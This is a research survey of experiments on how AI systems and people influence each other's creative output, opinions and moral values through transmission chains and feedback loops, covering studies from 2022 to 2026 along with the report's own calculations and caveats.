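In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked at whether a person's influence depends on their role in the chain. Each story went through six stages. One contributor planned it, another wrote a draft, and two rounds of reviewing and revising followed. In some chains people did all the work, and in others GPT-4 Turbo did. In four other conditions, people had one of the four roles and GPT-4 Turbo had the other three.

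The study had 333 writers and about 24 chains in each condition. Another 227 people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 7. The researchers measured diversity as how much a story differed in meaning from others on the same theme, where 0 is no difference.

All-AI chains scored higher for creativity than all-human ones (5.10 against 4.35) but much lower for diversity (0.19 against 0.53). For example, two separate AI chains both came up with a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter. The table shows the results when people took a single role.

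| People's role | Diversity of the final stories | Change since the first draft |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Writing the draft | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| Reviewing | 0.21 | small rise, as in all-AI chains |
| Revising | 0.40 | +0.23 |

Stories that people had revised ended up closer to the all-human chains, and stories that people had planned were about halfway between the all-human and all-AI chains. Stories that people had drafted or reviewed stayed closer to the all-AI chains. None of the four conditions differed reliably from the all-AI chains in creativity, although the stories that people had revised had the lowest average, at 4.54.

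To find out why, Li and colleagues had another model classify the changes each contributor made to the story in the all-human and all-AI chains. About 22% of people's changes removed part of the plot or turned it into something else. GPT-4 Turbo mostly reworded the existing text (44% of its changes) or added detail to it (10%). A person's plan survived fairly well because the later AI stages kept its plot and changed the wording. A person reviewing the story could only make suggestions, which GPT-4 Turbo mostly ignored. A person revising it changed the text directly, and in the last round no model worked on it afterwards.

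The comparison between roles isn't quite fair, because reviewing and revising each happened twice, so chains in those conditions had two people while the others had one. Given this difference, planning looks better, since one planner added nearly as much diversity as two revisers, and reviewing looks even worse. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model. The team made it more random and gave it different personas, which made its stories more varied, but still less varied than people's.

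These experiments used stories, and a chain of six stages is too short to show where a longer one would settle. But the results suggest that the number of people in a loop is a poor guide to their influence. Someone who comments on a model's moral advice may affect what the next reader sees much less than someone who sets the question or edits the answer.

### Searching for a hidden word

Stories have no right answer, so it's hard to say whether the mixed groups did better or just did something different. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), by a group that included several of the same researchers, used a game with a right answer. Players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass", and after each guess they saw a score for how close their guess was in meaning to the hidden word. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses. Each new player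 saw the best guess from the previous round and its score.

The team ran 200 games in each condition. In one, 210 people took part, with a different person playing each round. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash played every round. In the mixed condition, chance decided whether Gemini or one of 114 people played next, and people played about five of the ten rounds on average. Another 179 people each played a whole game alone.

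The mixed groups did better overall than either the human-only groups or Gemini alone. Their best guess in each round scored 88 on average, compared with 65 for Gemini alone, and an exact match would have scored about 202. The human-only groups came second overall but had caught up with the mixed groups by the last two rounds. The variety of guesses in the mixed games fell between the other two conditions, with 58% of guesses being different words, compared with 37% for Gemini alone and a higher share in the human-only games.

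Gemini's behaviour explains most of the improvement. When it played alone, it stayed close to the previous best guess in 99% of rounds, even if that guess had a poor score. People searched further away when the score was low than when it was high. In the mixed games, a person could move the search to a more promising area, which Gemini then explored. Gemini scored much better in mixed games than alone, while people scored about the same as they did in human-only groups.

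A control experiment tested whether any two different players would do as well as the human–AI groups. Games that mixed Gemini with GPT-5.1 averaged 73, which was better than either model alone but closed only about a third of the gap between Gemini and the human–AI groups. Making Gemini's word choices more random didn't help. Li and colleagues also gave Gemini either the full history of guesses or written advice from earlier players, but neither made a significant difference.

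Adding people changed what Gemini produced because Gemini followed whatever hint it received, and people's hints differed from its own. This is high responsiveness again, but it did no harm here because everyone could see from the score whether a new direction was better. On a question with no score, Gemini would have followed a person's hint toward a bad answer as readily as toward a good one.

### An algorithm's advice that soon disappeared

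In all these experiments the machine kept taking turns. But an AI system might also contribute once and leave people to pass its contribution on. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) examines how long such a contribution lasts.

Players in the experiment made eight moves through a network of six nodes, and each move gained or lost them points. People tend to reject a path that starts with a big loss, even when it leads to bigger gains. The researchers built an algorithm with the opposite tendency. They tuned it to score about as well as a person overall, so that they could study the effect of a different bias rather than greater skill.

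The experiment used 800 networks and ran two chains of eight players on each, for 1,600 chains in total. In half of the chains, the algorithm played second. The human players came from a pool of 177 people, who played up to 80 networks each and never saw the same one twice. Each player watched an animation of the previous player's moves, saw the score, and then had 15 seconds to enter a path. No player knew whether the previous player was a person or an algorithm.

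People who played soon after the algorithm scored higher than people at the same point in the human-only chains. The gain quickly faded further down the chain, although Brinkmann and colleagues had predicted that it would last, and the mixed chains ended up close to the human-only ones. People copied a path less accurately if it went against their dislike of early losses, so the algorithm's best solutions were the hardest to pass on.

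In hindsight, the theory of chains gives a good reason to expect this result. The algorithm took only one turn, so its solution was effectively a new starting point for a chain of people, and the influence of a starting point gradually fades in a chain of similar learners. The experiment didn't test an algorithm that took every second turn, which would have been a permanent part of the chain and could have changed where the chain settled.

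### A strategy that people kept

Some of the same researchers later got a very different result. They had asked in a project description, *AI-Driven Cultural Evolution* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development), whether people could hold on to an unusual but better AI solution if they could choose successful players to learn from. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,155 people in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*.

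The new networks had 12 nodes, and players made ten moves. Someone who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points. Someone who accepted three small losses first could reach the part of the network with the largest rewards and earn up to 2,650. The researchers trained machine players by trial and error for about five minutes, until they found this strategy.

The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three players in the first generation were machines. All other players were human, including everyone in later generations. Each new player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. For each of four networks, the new player watched the chosen player's solution, repeated it and then tried the network alone. Finally, each new player solved four new networks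 for the next generation to learn from.

In the human-only populations, one of 600 people discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 mixed populations, people learned it from the machines, and in nine of them people kept using it in every later generation. About 90% of the first learners chose to copy a machine, and by the last generation every player's chain of teachers led back to a machine. Between 30% and 50% of people in each generation could describe the strategy in writing, so many understood it and weren't just copying moves.

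The two experiments differed in three ways that probably matter:

- The later strategy was easier to learn. It came down to a rule, accepting losses early, that worked on every network, and people practised it four times with feedback. In 2022 they saw one path once and had a few seconds to reproduce it.
- Its advantage was easier to see. The machines clearly outscored people, whereas the 2022 algorithm was only about as good as a person overall.
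- People could choose whom to copy. A player who failed to learn the strategy did little damage if someone else in the same generation had learned it, because the next generation could copy that person instead. In 2022, each player was the only link to the next.

Since all three changed at once, the experiments alone can't show which change was decisive. Brinkmann and colleagues also simulated the process and found that adding machines made no lasting difference when learners copied someone at random. When learners copied the best player they saw, a machine's strategy could survive if it was hard for people to discover but not too hard to pass on. Their pilot experiments support the condition about passing strategies on, since people couldn't learn or transmit strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves.

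The machines' influence also seemed to be weakening. In the first generation after the machines, people in the mixed populations scored about 405 points more than people in the human-only ones, but by the last generation the difference was about 229 points. "Still in use" meant only that a generation's best player was using the strategy. Five generations are too few to tell whether the advantage would have levelled off or disappeared.

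The study has since appeared in *Nature Communications*. The experiment tested only how people learn from machines, although the press release for the published version, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), presents people and machines as learning from each other in a single process. The machines had learned by playing the game, without any data from people, and they left after the first generation. The result also depends on scores that everybody could see and trust, and people who disagree about a moral question usually have no comparable measure to settle it.

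### A small bias that grew

The machines in the puzzle experiments introduced something that people lacked. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) instead studied a bias that began with people. In their main experiment, an AI system learned a slight human bias, amplified it, and passed it on to new people.

In the first stage of the experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. They answered "more sad" 53% of the time, although exactly half of the sets were more sad. Most of this small bias came from the early trials, before people had got used to the task.

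The researchers then trained a neural network for classifying images on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new sets of faces as "more sad". This bias came from the answers it was trained on, because when the researchers trained it on the correct answers instead, it was 96% accurate and almost unbiased.

Finally, 50 new people did the task. Before they saw any of the network's answers, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Then, in each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. They did so in about a third of the trials where the two answers differed. More importantly, their first answers also shifted toward "more sad", even though they gave these before seeing the network's answer about the same faces. They chose "more sad" first in 56% of trials on average, and in 61% by the last block.

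In a human-only version of the experiment, 50 people took the network's place and studied the first group's answers. They chose "more sad" 55% of the time, which wasn't reliably different from the first group, and people who then saw their answers didn't become more biased. So the people who worked with the network had moved away from the human-only result and toward the network's. By a calculation made for this report, they had covered an average of about 40% of the distance from their starting point to the network's 65%, and about 75% by the end.

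Glickman and Sharot attribute the amplification to noise in people's answers. They retrained the network on labels that were random except that 53% were "more sad", and it then answered "more sad" every time. When they trained it on otherwise correct labels with the same small bias, it leaned toward "more sad" by only 3 percentage points, the same as its training data.

This is how a maximising learner behaves, whereas a sampling learner would have passed the bias on unchanged. If retraining magnifies slight leanings in people's moral judgments in the same way, the effect would be largest on the questions where their answers are least consistent. This is a conjecture, because the network was far simpler than a language model and judged faces rather than moral questions.

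People's beliefs about their partner also mattered. When the researchers presented the network's answers as another person's, or people's answers as an AI's, people still became more biased, but less in both cases than when they knew the answers came from an AI. So both the network's more consistent bias and people's view of AI seem to have contributed. People's judgments improved, however, when they worked with an accurate AI system.

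In the invented-language experiment, Llama kept adjusting to its partner, and the language the pair produced was closer to the human ones. The network that judged faces, by contrast, had stopped learning before the new participants met it, so its responsiveness to them in the earlier formula was zero and only their judgments could change.

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, in which small errors grow into much larger ones. Their experiment shows only one round of that process, because they didn't retrain the network on the new participants' answers. Those answers leaned further toward "more sad" than the first group's, so a network trained on them might well have been more biased than the first. But the first group had corrected most of their bias with practice, going from 57% "more sad" answers in their first block of trials to 52% afterwards. If people kept correcting themselves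 between encounters with the AI, the bias could stop growing or even shrink.

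## How far do these findings reach opinions and moral values?

A model can pull people's values toward its own only if the two sets of values differ. In the earlier formula for an alternating chain, people's long-run view moves by the weight of the model's prior times the distance between the two priors. If people and models both start at 80% for a strict norm of promise-keeping, they stay there, however much they defer to each other.

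### Where models' moral judgements differ from people's

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models a survey of 116 short scenarios that a nationally representative sample of Americans had already answered. The survey draws on moral foundations theory, which traces moral intuitions to six values: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In most scenarios someone violates one of these values, and respondents rate how wrong the violation is from 0 to 4.

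The models ranked the types of violation in roughly the same order as people. But on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. Moral foundations theory associates this pattern with American liberals. The gap was widest for violations of loyalty, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly.

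Kirgis also found that, for most developers, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings. If that continued, the potential pull would grow with each generation of models. But *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models matched people's moral and political values more closely. The models Kirgis tested all date from 2025 or earlier. The human ratings come from a survey published in 2015, so part of the gap could reflect changes in American attitudes since then.

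*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap between models' moral verdicts and people's. It uses 1,618 dilemmas posted on an online advice forum, with about 52,000 verdicts from other users on whether the poster had behaved acceptably. For each dilemma, the researchers asked ten models for as many verdicts as there were human ones. The share of "acceptable" verdicts from the best single models differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average. Models and people mostly agreed when nearly all the people agreed. When people were evenly split, the difference for GPT models rose to about 34 points, because the models often kept giving the same verdict, usually "acceptable".

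Suppose people and models in a loop each give half the weight to what they receive from the other and half to their own prior. The model's prior then has a third of the weight in people's long-run view, so a gap of 34 points would eventually shift people's verdicts by about 11 points. This is only an illustration, since none of the experiments described so far measured either weight for moral verdicts.

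Russo and colleagues also sorted the reasons behind the verdicts into 60 values. The ten values that models mentioned most made up 81.6% of all their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine values appeared in both top tens, so the models were mostly repeating the community's most common reasons and leaving out the rest.

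Part of this difference may come from the method. The forum's users read the original posts, but the models read retellings by GPT-4o mini, which may have left out details that prompted less common reasons. The difference also depends on the prompt. When the researchers told models which values people tend to raise on a topic, the match with human verdicts improved by 64% and the diversity of values rose by 13%.

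Models similarly favored common values when they wrote the morals of stories. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) found that their morals mentioned security and benevolence more often than people's did, and power, achievement and hedonism less often. People still strongly preferred the models' morals. In a loop where people and a model influence each other, this could make people more responsive to the model.

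More recent models can agree with people about what is wrong and still give different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict of three human annotators on 88% to 89% of 500 items. For some items, annotators and models also chose which of ten principles, such as harm or promise-keeping, made an act wrong. On everyday cases, the overlap between two sets of chosen principles, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.35 between a person and a model, 0.42 between two people, and 0.69 between two models. People agreed with each other only a little more than with the models. The models' similarity to one another is more striking, but the study had only five annotators in total, so the human figure could easily be unusual.

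*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found an even smaller gap between the priorities of models and people. Ten models and 47 people ranked broad values in much the same order, though the models gave higher scores throughout and varied less among themselves. The paper also found that the values models stated were only weakly related to the ones they acted on, so a questionnaire may miss the values that matter in a chain.

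### What models expect from a stranger

Yan and colleagues used iterated in-context learning instead of a questionnaire to study the Trust Game, in which two players each start with $10. One player sends some of it to the other, the experimenter triples the amount, and the other player decides how much to return. In each prompt, a model read about five such exchanges and predicted what fraction a player would return next time.

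In a meta-analysis of games between people, players returned 37% on average. Of the 20 models, GPT-4.1 had the prior closest to the human distribution. Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.2 expected players to return less than people do. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had priors with two peaks, so an average would describe them badly.

These priors are more trustworthy than GPT-4's for coin flips. Yan and colleagues started the chains at nine different rates, from 10% to 90%, and a standard test indicated that the chains had converged. A model that only copied the rate it saw would probably have failed this test, because each prompt described what happened to $75, and chance changes the rate only slowly when there is that much data. The evidence that the priors guide how the models behave is weaker. Predictions from GPT-4.1's recovered prior correlated at 0.82 with the amounts it returned when it played,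 but predictions from the human prior did almost as well, and a flat prior reached 0.79.

The comparison with people is also indirect, because the human figures show what players returned, whereas the models predicted what someone else would return. And expectations differ from values, since someone can expect strangers to return little and still think those strangers ought to return more. But if a model tells people that others seldom return much, they may become less willing to do so themselves, which would make the lower expectation come true.

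### Opinions in a network of people and Grok

The experiment most like the loop concerns an opinion, although not a moral one. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) describes how statements spread through a five-by-five grid like the one in the story experiment. Each statement was an answer to whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease, and slightly more than half of the starting answers were yes.

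In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position in a network read statements from neighbouring positions and chose the one they thought the group would most likely agree with. They then rewrote it to reflect the group's views. One network had 200 people, another had only Grok-4-Fast, and a third split its turns equally between people and Grok. Nobody knew which statements came from AI.

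Another model scored each statement 1 for yes, −1 for no, and 0 for neutral or mixed. The researchers measured polarization as the variance of these scores, which ranges from 0, when every statement has the same score, to 1. It began close to 1. They also calculated the correlation between each statement's score and the average score of its neighbours.

| Network | Final polarization | Correlation with neighbours |
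|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Grok only (average of 21 runs) | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Half people, half Grok | 0.20 | 0.61 |

By these numbers, agreement was higher in the mixed network than in either of the others. Statements that answered no disappeared from it, leaving only yes and neutral ones. Gaubert and colleagues suggest that Grok may have helped bring the two sides together, for example by writing statements that combined both positions.

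Chance could also explain the result, because the researchers ran the human-only and mixed networks only once each. The 95% confidence interval for the Grok-only average runs from 0.22 to 0.49. Based on that interval, a calculation made for this report suggests that single Grok-only runs typically differed from their average by about 0.3, more than the difference between the mixed and human-only networks.

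The instructions may affect the results as much as the participants do. Asking everyone for the group's view encourages agreement, and when the researchers asked Grok for its own opinion instead, its final polarization averaged 0.57. The human participants never gave their own opinions, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's beliefs changed. Low polarization also doesn't show that a network moved toward the model's answer, since the network could reach it by agreeing on either answer. There is also evidence on the red meat question, which people could in principle use to correct an error.

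### How a judge changes a model's leaning

In retraining, someone or something has to choose which answers a model learns from. A five-week project on "value dynamics" measured how that choice changes a model's leaning over several rounds of retraining. Its author reported the project in a forum post rather than a reviewed paper.

The author first trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt. A judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it preferred, and the author trained the model on those two. The author then measured this tendency again with prompts not used in training.

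Two numbers predict the change. *Spread* is the standard deviation of the leaning among the six answers. *Agreement* is the correlation between the leaning and the judge's preferences, so it is positive if the judge tends to prefer riskier answers and negative if it prefers safer ones. The prediction is

average of kept answers − average of all six = spread × agreement

This form suits a judge that keeps two of six answers. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top two average 0.95 standard deviations above the mean. So a judge that selects only for the leaning shifts the average by about one standard deviation, and a judge that also selects for other things shifts it by less.

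If half the answers to each prompt are risky (a spread of 0.5) and agreement is 0.4, about 70% of the kept answers should be risky. If the model learns to match them and agreement stays the same, the risky share rises to 88% in the next round and nearly 100% in the one after. By then the answers have almost no spread, so the judge has little left to choose between.

The real models roughly followed this pattern. Spread multiplied by agreement explained 80% of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the full set. After each round of training, the model's leaning differed from that of the kept answers by an average of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an error of 0.13 for assuming no change. The author could also predict where a whole run would end using only numbers from the first round. The average error of these predictions was 0.12, compared with 0.43 for assuming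 no change.

The outcome here depends on both which answers the judge favours and how the model leaned at the start. In one run, the leaning had climbed near the top of the scale, but it reversed after the author introduced a judge that always favoured the least risky answer. In another, the answers had become so similar that the leaning stopped changing until the author added some answers from the original model.

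If people were the judges, their values would enter through agreement, but only where the model's answers differed. Russo and colleagues found a narrow set of reasons, which suggests that raters may have little to choose between on some values. This is a conjecture, because the project had no human judges and a taste for gambles is a value only in a loose sense. A clear weakness of the forecasts was that agreement changed as the answers changed, which moved the leaning in opposite directions in some runs that differed only in their random seed.

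### Rules passed along chains of people

Liu's list of what researchers have studied with chains of language models includes cooperation and invented languages but not moral values. Studies with chains of people have come closer to moral values. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols, 2025), advice turned into a prohibition within four generations.

The participants read about an island with two kinds of creature, Hibbles and Glerks. In one version, they learned that purple berries are poisonous to Glerks. They then imagined being a Glerk parent and wrote what they would tell their child. Each person in the next generation read one of these messages, chosen at random, and wrote a new one. All participants also rated statements such as "It is forbidden for Glerks to eat purple berries" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

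The original text contained nothing about rules. People who read it rated "forbidden" at 3.48 on average, about the middle of the scale, but by the fourth generation the rating was 4.32. The rating for "Glerks are punished for eating purple berries" rose from 3.21 to 3.82. The same thing happened with rivers, trees, bushes and caves.

Partington and colleagues explain this with two weak biases. Teachers like to be brief, so they tend to keep the instruction ("Don't eat the purple berries") and drop the reason. Learners who get an instruction without a reason tend to take it as a rule. In a further study, where the berries were merely "icky", people who received only the instruction rated "forbidden" about 1.25 points higher than people who also received a reason. By the last generation of that study, many people also thought the berries were unsafe, though nobody had said so at the start.

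Participants could even apply a rule to the wrong group. When the original text said that the berries were dangerous to Hibbles, Glerk "parents" increasingly told their own children not to eat them. By the fourth generation, 44% of messages were bare instructions of this kind.

Another set of chains began with a rule that Glerks were not allowed to eat the berries. The rule survived, and the "forbidden" rating was still 4.93 in the fourth generation. But the rating was slowly falling in these chains, while it was rising in the chains that began with a danger. Chains with the same stationary distribution would approach each other in this way. Four generations are too few to show whether the ratings would have converged, and they still differed clearly depending on the starting text in the last generation.

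This is good evidence that small biases in teaching can change the moral status of an act without anyone intending it. A model that shortens its advice could have the same effect. Gemini's chains, for example, lost half of their hedging phrases in one step. But participants reported what the Glerks' rules were, not what they themselves thought was wrong. All were American adults, each learned from a single message, and none had any reason to want the berries.

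In *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, Yu and Thompson (2026) studied what happens when people who have learned different norms meet. In their game, two players chose spaces in a virtual car park at the same time. They paid a high price if they chose the same space and got a discount if they chose different spaces of the same colour. The researchers taught each of 1,348 people one of three norms that earlier players had invented. Under one norm, players took turns getting the cheapest space that qualified for the discount.

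After eight rounds, some pairs could discuss their strategy. Among pairs whose members had learned different norms, 52% of those who could talk then followed one of those norms, but only 11% of those who couldn't. Even when both players had learned the same norm, 59% of pairs followed it with discussion and only 24% without.

Some of the pairs who couldn't talk coordinated on a simpler but unfair arrangement, in which one player always got the better space. This shows that when people with different norms meet, they can settle on a third norm that is not a compromise between the two, which a formula with a single scale can't represent. It doesn't show that people prefer unfairness, because the fairer norms in this game were also more complicated. The experiment covered only one step of transmission, so these simpler norms might have changed again in later steps.

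### Are values learned from examples at all?

Treating norms as hypotheses is most convincing when a learner is inferring other people's norms, because her inferences can be right or wrong. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) simulates agents that do this by approximately Bayesian updating and examines when norms survive from one generation to the next. *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks* (2024) cites a 2019 study by Hsu and colleagues that used chains to recover people's priors about moral categories of words.

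Examples can also change what people want for themselves. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning* (2024) used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Participants responded to offers for themselves before and after making decisions for a "teacher" whose feedback reflected particular views about fairness. They could learn to dislike unequal splits in this way, even those that favoured them.

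But people often acquire values in ways that don't look like inference from a sample. A child may adopt her grandmother's honesty because she loves her grandmother, and a convert may take on a whole code of conduct by joining a community. Other people follow a rule because they fear punishment, or give one up because they find an argument against it convincing. Bayes' rule also doesn't settle whether a learner should live by a norm she has correctly inferred.

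There may also be no agreed fact that would show a moral view to be mistaken. This is a problem for the Bayesian description, since it's unclear what a probability for a value would be a probability of. But it helps the prediction of drift, because the convergence proof assumes that nobody checks what they hear against the world, which is more realistic for a disputed moral question than for the effects of red meat.

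A defender of the chain model can also give up Bayesian inference and keep only biased copying. The alternating-chain formula requires only that each learner end up between what she was taught and a view she tends to return to. That view can come from a prior, from temperament or from loyalty to her family.

This reply supports the general prediction of drift, but not the more exact result that a chain settles at its learners' prior probabilities. It also assumes that a learner is equally responsive to every speaker, when responsiveness can depend on who is speaking. Suppose people distrust AI systems on moral questions and react against them, so that their responsiveness is −0.2, while that of models is 0.5. With the usual starting points for the strict norm, 80% for people and 20% for models, the formula predicts that people will settle at about 85%, further from the models' starting point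 than they were at first.

When learners choose their role models, the structure of the chain changes because a few admired people can teach many others, as when players in the network game chose whom to copy. Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024), in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, predict that the reinforcement of norms is what sustains differences between cultures. If people punish anyone who departs from a norm, a learner may voice it without believing in it, and the next learner will hear only what she said.

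Argument is the hardest thing to fit into these models. Two people who disagree about how strictly promises bind may conclude that it depends on whether the person who received the promise has relied on it. Their conclusion isn't a compromise between strict and lenient, and possibly neither person leaned toward it before they talked.

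## What changes when one model serves many people and keeps learning from them?

A widely used AI system is more like the hub of a wheel than a link in a chain, because its developer trains it on what many people write and prefer, and it then answers all of them. Someone's opinion can reach the model, come back to her in its answer, and look like independent confirmation. Double counting is the mistake of treating a view partly copied from oneself or from a shared source as independent evidence.

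### Jurors who can read each other's votes

Double counting can distort judgments even in a simple chain of people. Navarro and colleagues simulated a jury of 12 taking a straw poll on a shared notepad. Each juror writes a vote for the plaintiff or the defendant, tears off the sheet and passes the pad on. The paper is thin, so the next juror can read the dents left by the previous vote. Everyone heard the same trial, so the dents contain no new evidence and a careful juror would ignore them.

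Suppose the trial left every juror 60% sure that the plaintiff should win, and each juror treats the previous vote as new evidence that is right 90% of the time. A juror who sees a vote for the plaintiff becomes (0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), or 93%, sure. One who sees a vote for the defendant falls to 14%. If jurors vote in proportion to these probabilities, a vote for the plaintiff is followed by one for the defendant 7% of the time, and a vote for the defendant is followed by one for the plaintiff 14% of the time. In the long run, 67% of votes favour the plaintiff, although the trial itself left no juror more than 60% sure. The jurors also tend to vote as a block, so the most common result is 12 votes for the plaintiff and the next most common is 12 for the defendant.

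This effect can make the trial evidence count at most twice. The trial alone gives odds of 1.5 to 1 for the plaintiff. By this report's own calculation, as jurors' trust in each other's votes approaches 100%, the long-run odds approach 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1 (69%).

Navarro and colleagues also mixed these jurors with an equal number who leaned only 40% toward the plaintiff and ignored the dents. The votes settled at 43% for the plaintiff, well below the 50% average of the two leanings. The independent jurors stayed at 40%, so the whole shift came from the trusting ones.

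### When confidence comes back multiplied

In a linear transmission chain, a person's opinion never returns to her. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when it does. Everyone in the model tries to estimate an unknown number and makes one imperfect measurement per round. Each person has a private belief, based only on her own measurements, and an overall belief that also includes what the AI system tells her. Other participants see only the overall belief. Each belief carries a degree of confidence, which increases by one unit with every measurement.

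Trust is the factor by which someone multiplies another participant's confidence before adding it to her own. A trust of 0 means ignoring the other participant, 1 means taking the stated confidence at face value, and 0.1 means counting ten units as one. A trust matrix lists how much each participant trusts every other. For one AI system and N − 1 users who never talk to each other, it has only two kinds of entry that aren't zero:

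- λ1 is the AI's trust in each user, which represents how strongly it learns from people's preferences.
- λ2 is each user's trust in the AI.

In each round, a participant's new confidence is her private confidence plus the trusted part of what others reported in the last round. Her estimate is the average of her private belief and the beliefs others reported, weighted by confidence. She mistakenly treats the AI's answer as independent, although it already contains what she told the AI.

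Suppose every user has one unit of confidence. The AI takes λ1 from each of them, for a total of (N − 1)λ1, and each user then takes λ2 of that total. After one round trip, each user's original unit has become (N − 1)λ1λ2 units. If this product is below 1, the recycled confidence shrinks with each round and the measurements lead everyone to the right answer. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while the measurements add only a steady amount, so new evidence soon makes almost no difference and the group stays at a wrong value. In simulations, beliefs approached the true value when the product was 0.9, but all 15 runs settled on a false value when it was 1.1.

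With 100 users, the threshold is easy to pass. Because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, any trust above 0.1 in both directions is enough, even if people and the AI discount each other's confidence by almost 90%. Qiu and colleagues also prove a version of this result in which trust varies between people and changes slowly over time.

They add the qualification that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. An opinion poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI divided a fixed amount of trust among its users, so that λ1 was 1/(N − 1), the product (N − 1)λ1λ2 would equal λ2. It would then exceed 1 only if users trusted the AI's stated confidence more than their own, regardless of how many users there were. An assistant with a single user passes the threshold only if λ1λ2 is above 1. The danger in a large group therefore depends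 on whether the AI becomes more confident as more people agree.

A "false" belief in this model may also be nearly right. The group settles on roughly the average of everyone's early measurements. In an original calculation with 100 users and a trust of 0.5 each way, the permanent error is less than a tenth of the typical error in one measurement. This assumes that only the users measure anything and that their errors are independent. If the early users share a prejudice, averaging won't remove it. On a moral question there may be no true number, and the model then predicts only that people's early opinions will last.

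### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. The language model GPT-4.1 Nano played both 100 people, with opinions taken from an online debating forum, and an "authority" that they consulted. The authority formed its views from the group's, so it had no knowledge of its own. The four topics were closer to values than those in most of the experiments so far. They included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court after a second cancer diagnosis.

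Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics the opinions converged near one extreme, around 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question they began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. Eight runs gave the same general result.

The instructions explain part of this. The simulated people were told that the authority was an expert, and they had to use fewer than ten words, take an unambiguous stance, and not call the issue complex. Those who might have settled on a middle position had to pick a side.

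The simulation also can't distinguish entrenchment from a bias in GPT-4.1 Nano, which played every part. A chain of identical learners ends at their shared prior, whatever the first one believed. In one published exchange, a simulated person said that Ginsburg had lost her legacy through pride. The authority replied that her decision reflected resilience and dedication, and the person then agreed. The reply could have come from the group's view or from the model's bias. Starting the same topic from opposite majorities would help distinguish the two, because entrenchment should lead to opposite end points and a shared bias to the same one.

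### What people typed into ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT through another website over a year. They removed about 98,000 conversations that looked automated and extracted the concepts from the rest. Most of the analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

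The concepts form a tree, with specific ones at the tips and general ones near the trunk. The diversity score for a set of messages depends on the average size of the smallest branch that contains two concepts picked at random from the messages. The score is 0 if all the concepts are identical and 1 if they are unrelated.

Over the year, the diversity of value-related concepts fell in people's messages to GPT-4 but rose in their messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both trends were statistically significant. Across all concepts, diversity fell in messages to both models.

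They then looked for sudden bends in the trend on the dates when the website switched to a new model version. Most other influences change gradually, so a bend on exactly those dates would suggest the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test. The evidence was weaker for the last GPT-3.5 version, where three other measures showed no clear change and a fourth pointed upward, though not quite significantly.

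A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for the date, their language and how they used the site. Each version update was associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). In an exploratory analysis, heavier use was associated with lower diversity among the most active users and higher diversity among light users. Qiu and colleagues suspect that light users who found ChatGPT unhelpful stopped using it, and that new users kept discovering things to do with it.

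They call all this early evidence and aren't certain why the drops occurred. They suggest that people may have divided their work differently between the expensive model and the cheap one, but doubt that this explains the gap for value-related concepts. A more basic problem is that a new version differs from the old one in much more than the human data in its training. If it writes better code or declines more questions about religion, people will ask it different things even if their views haven't changed.

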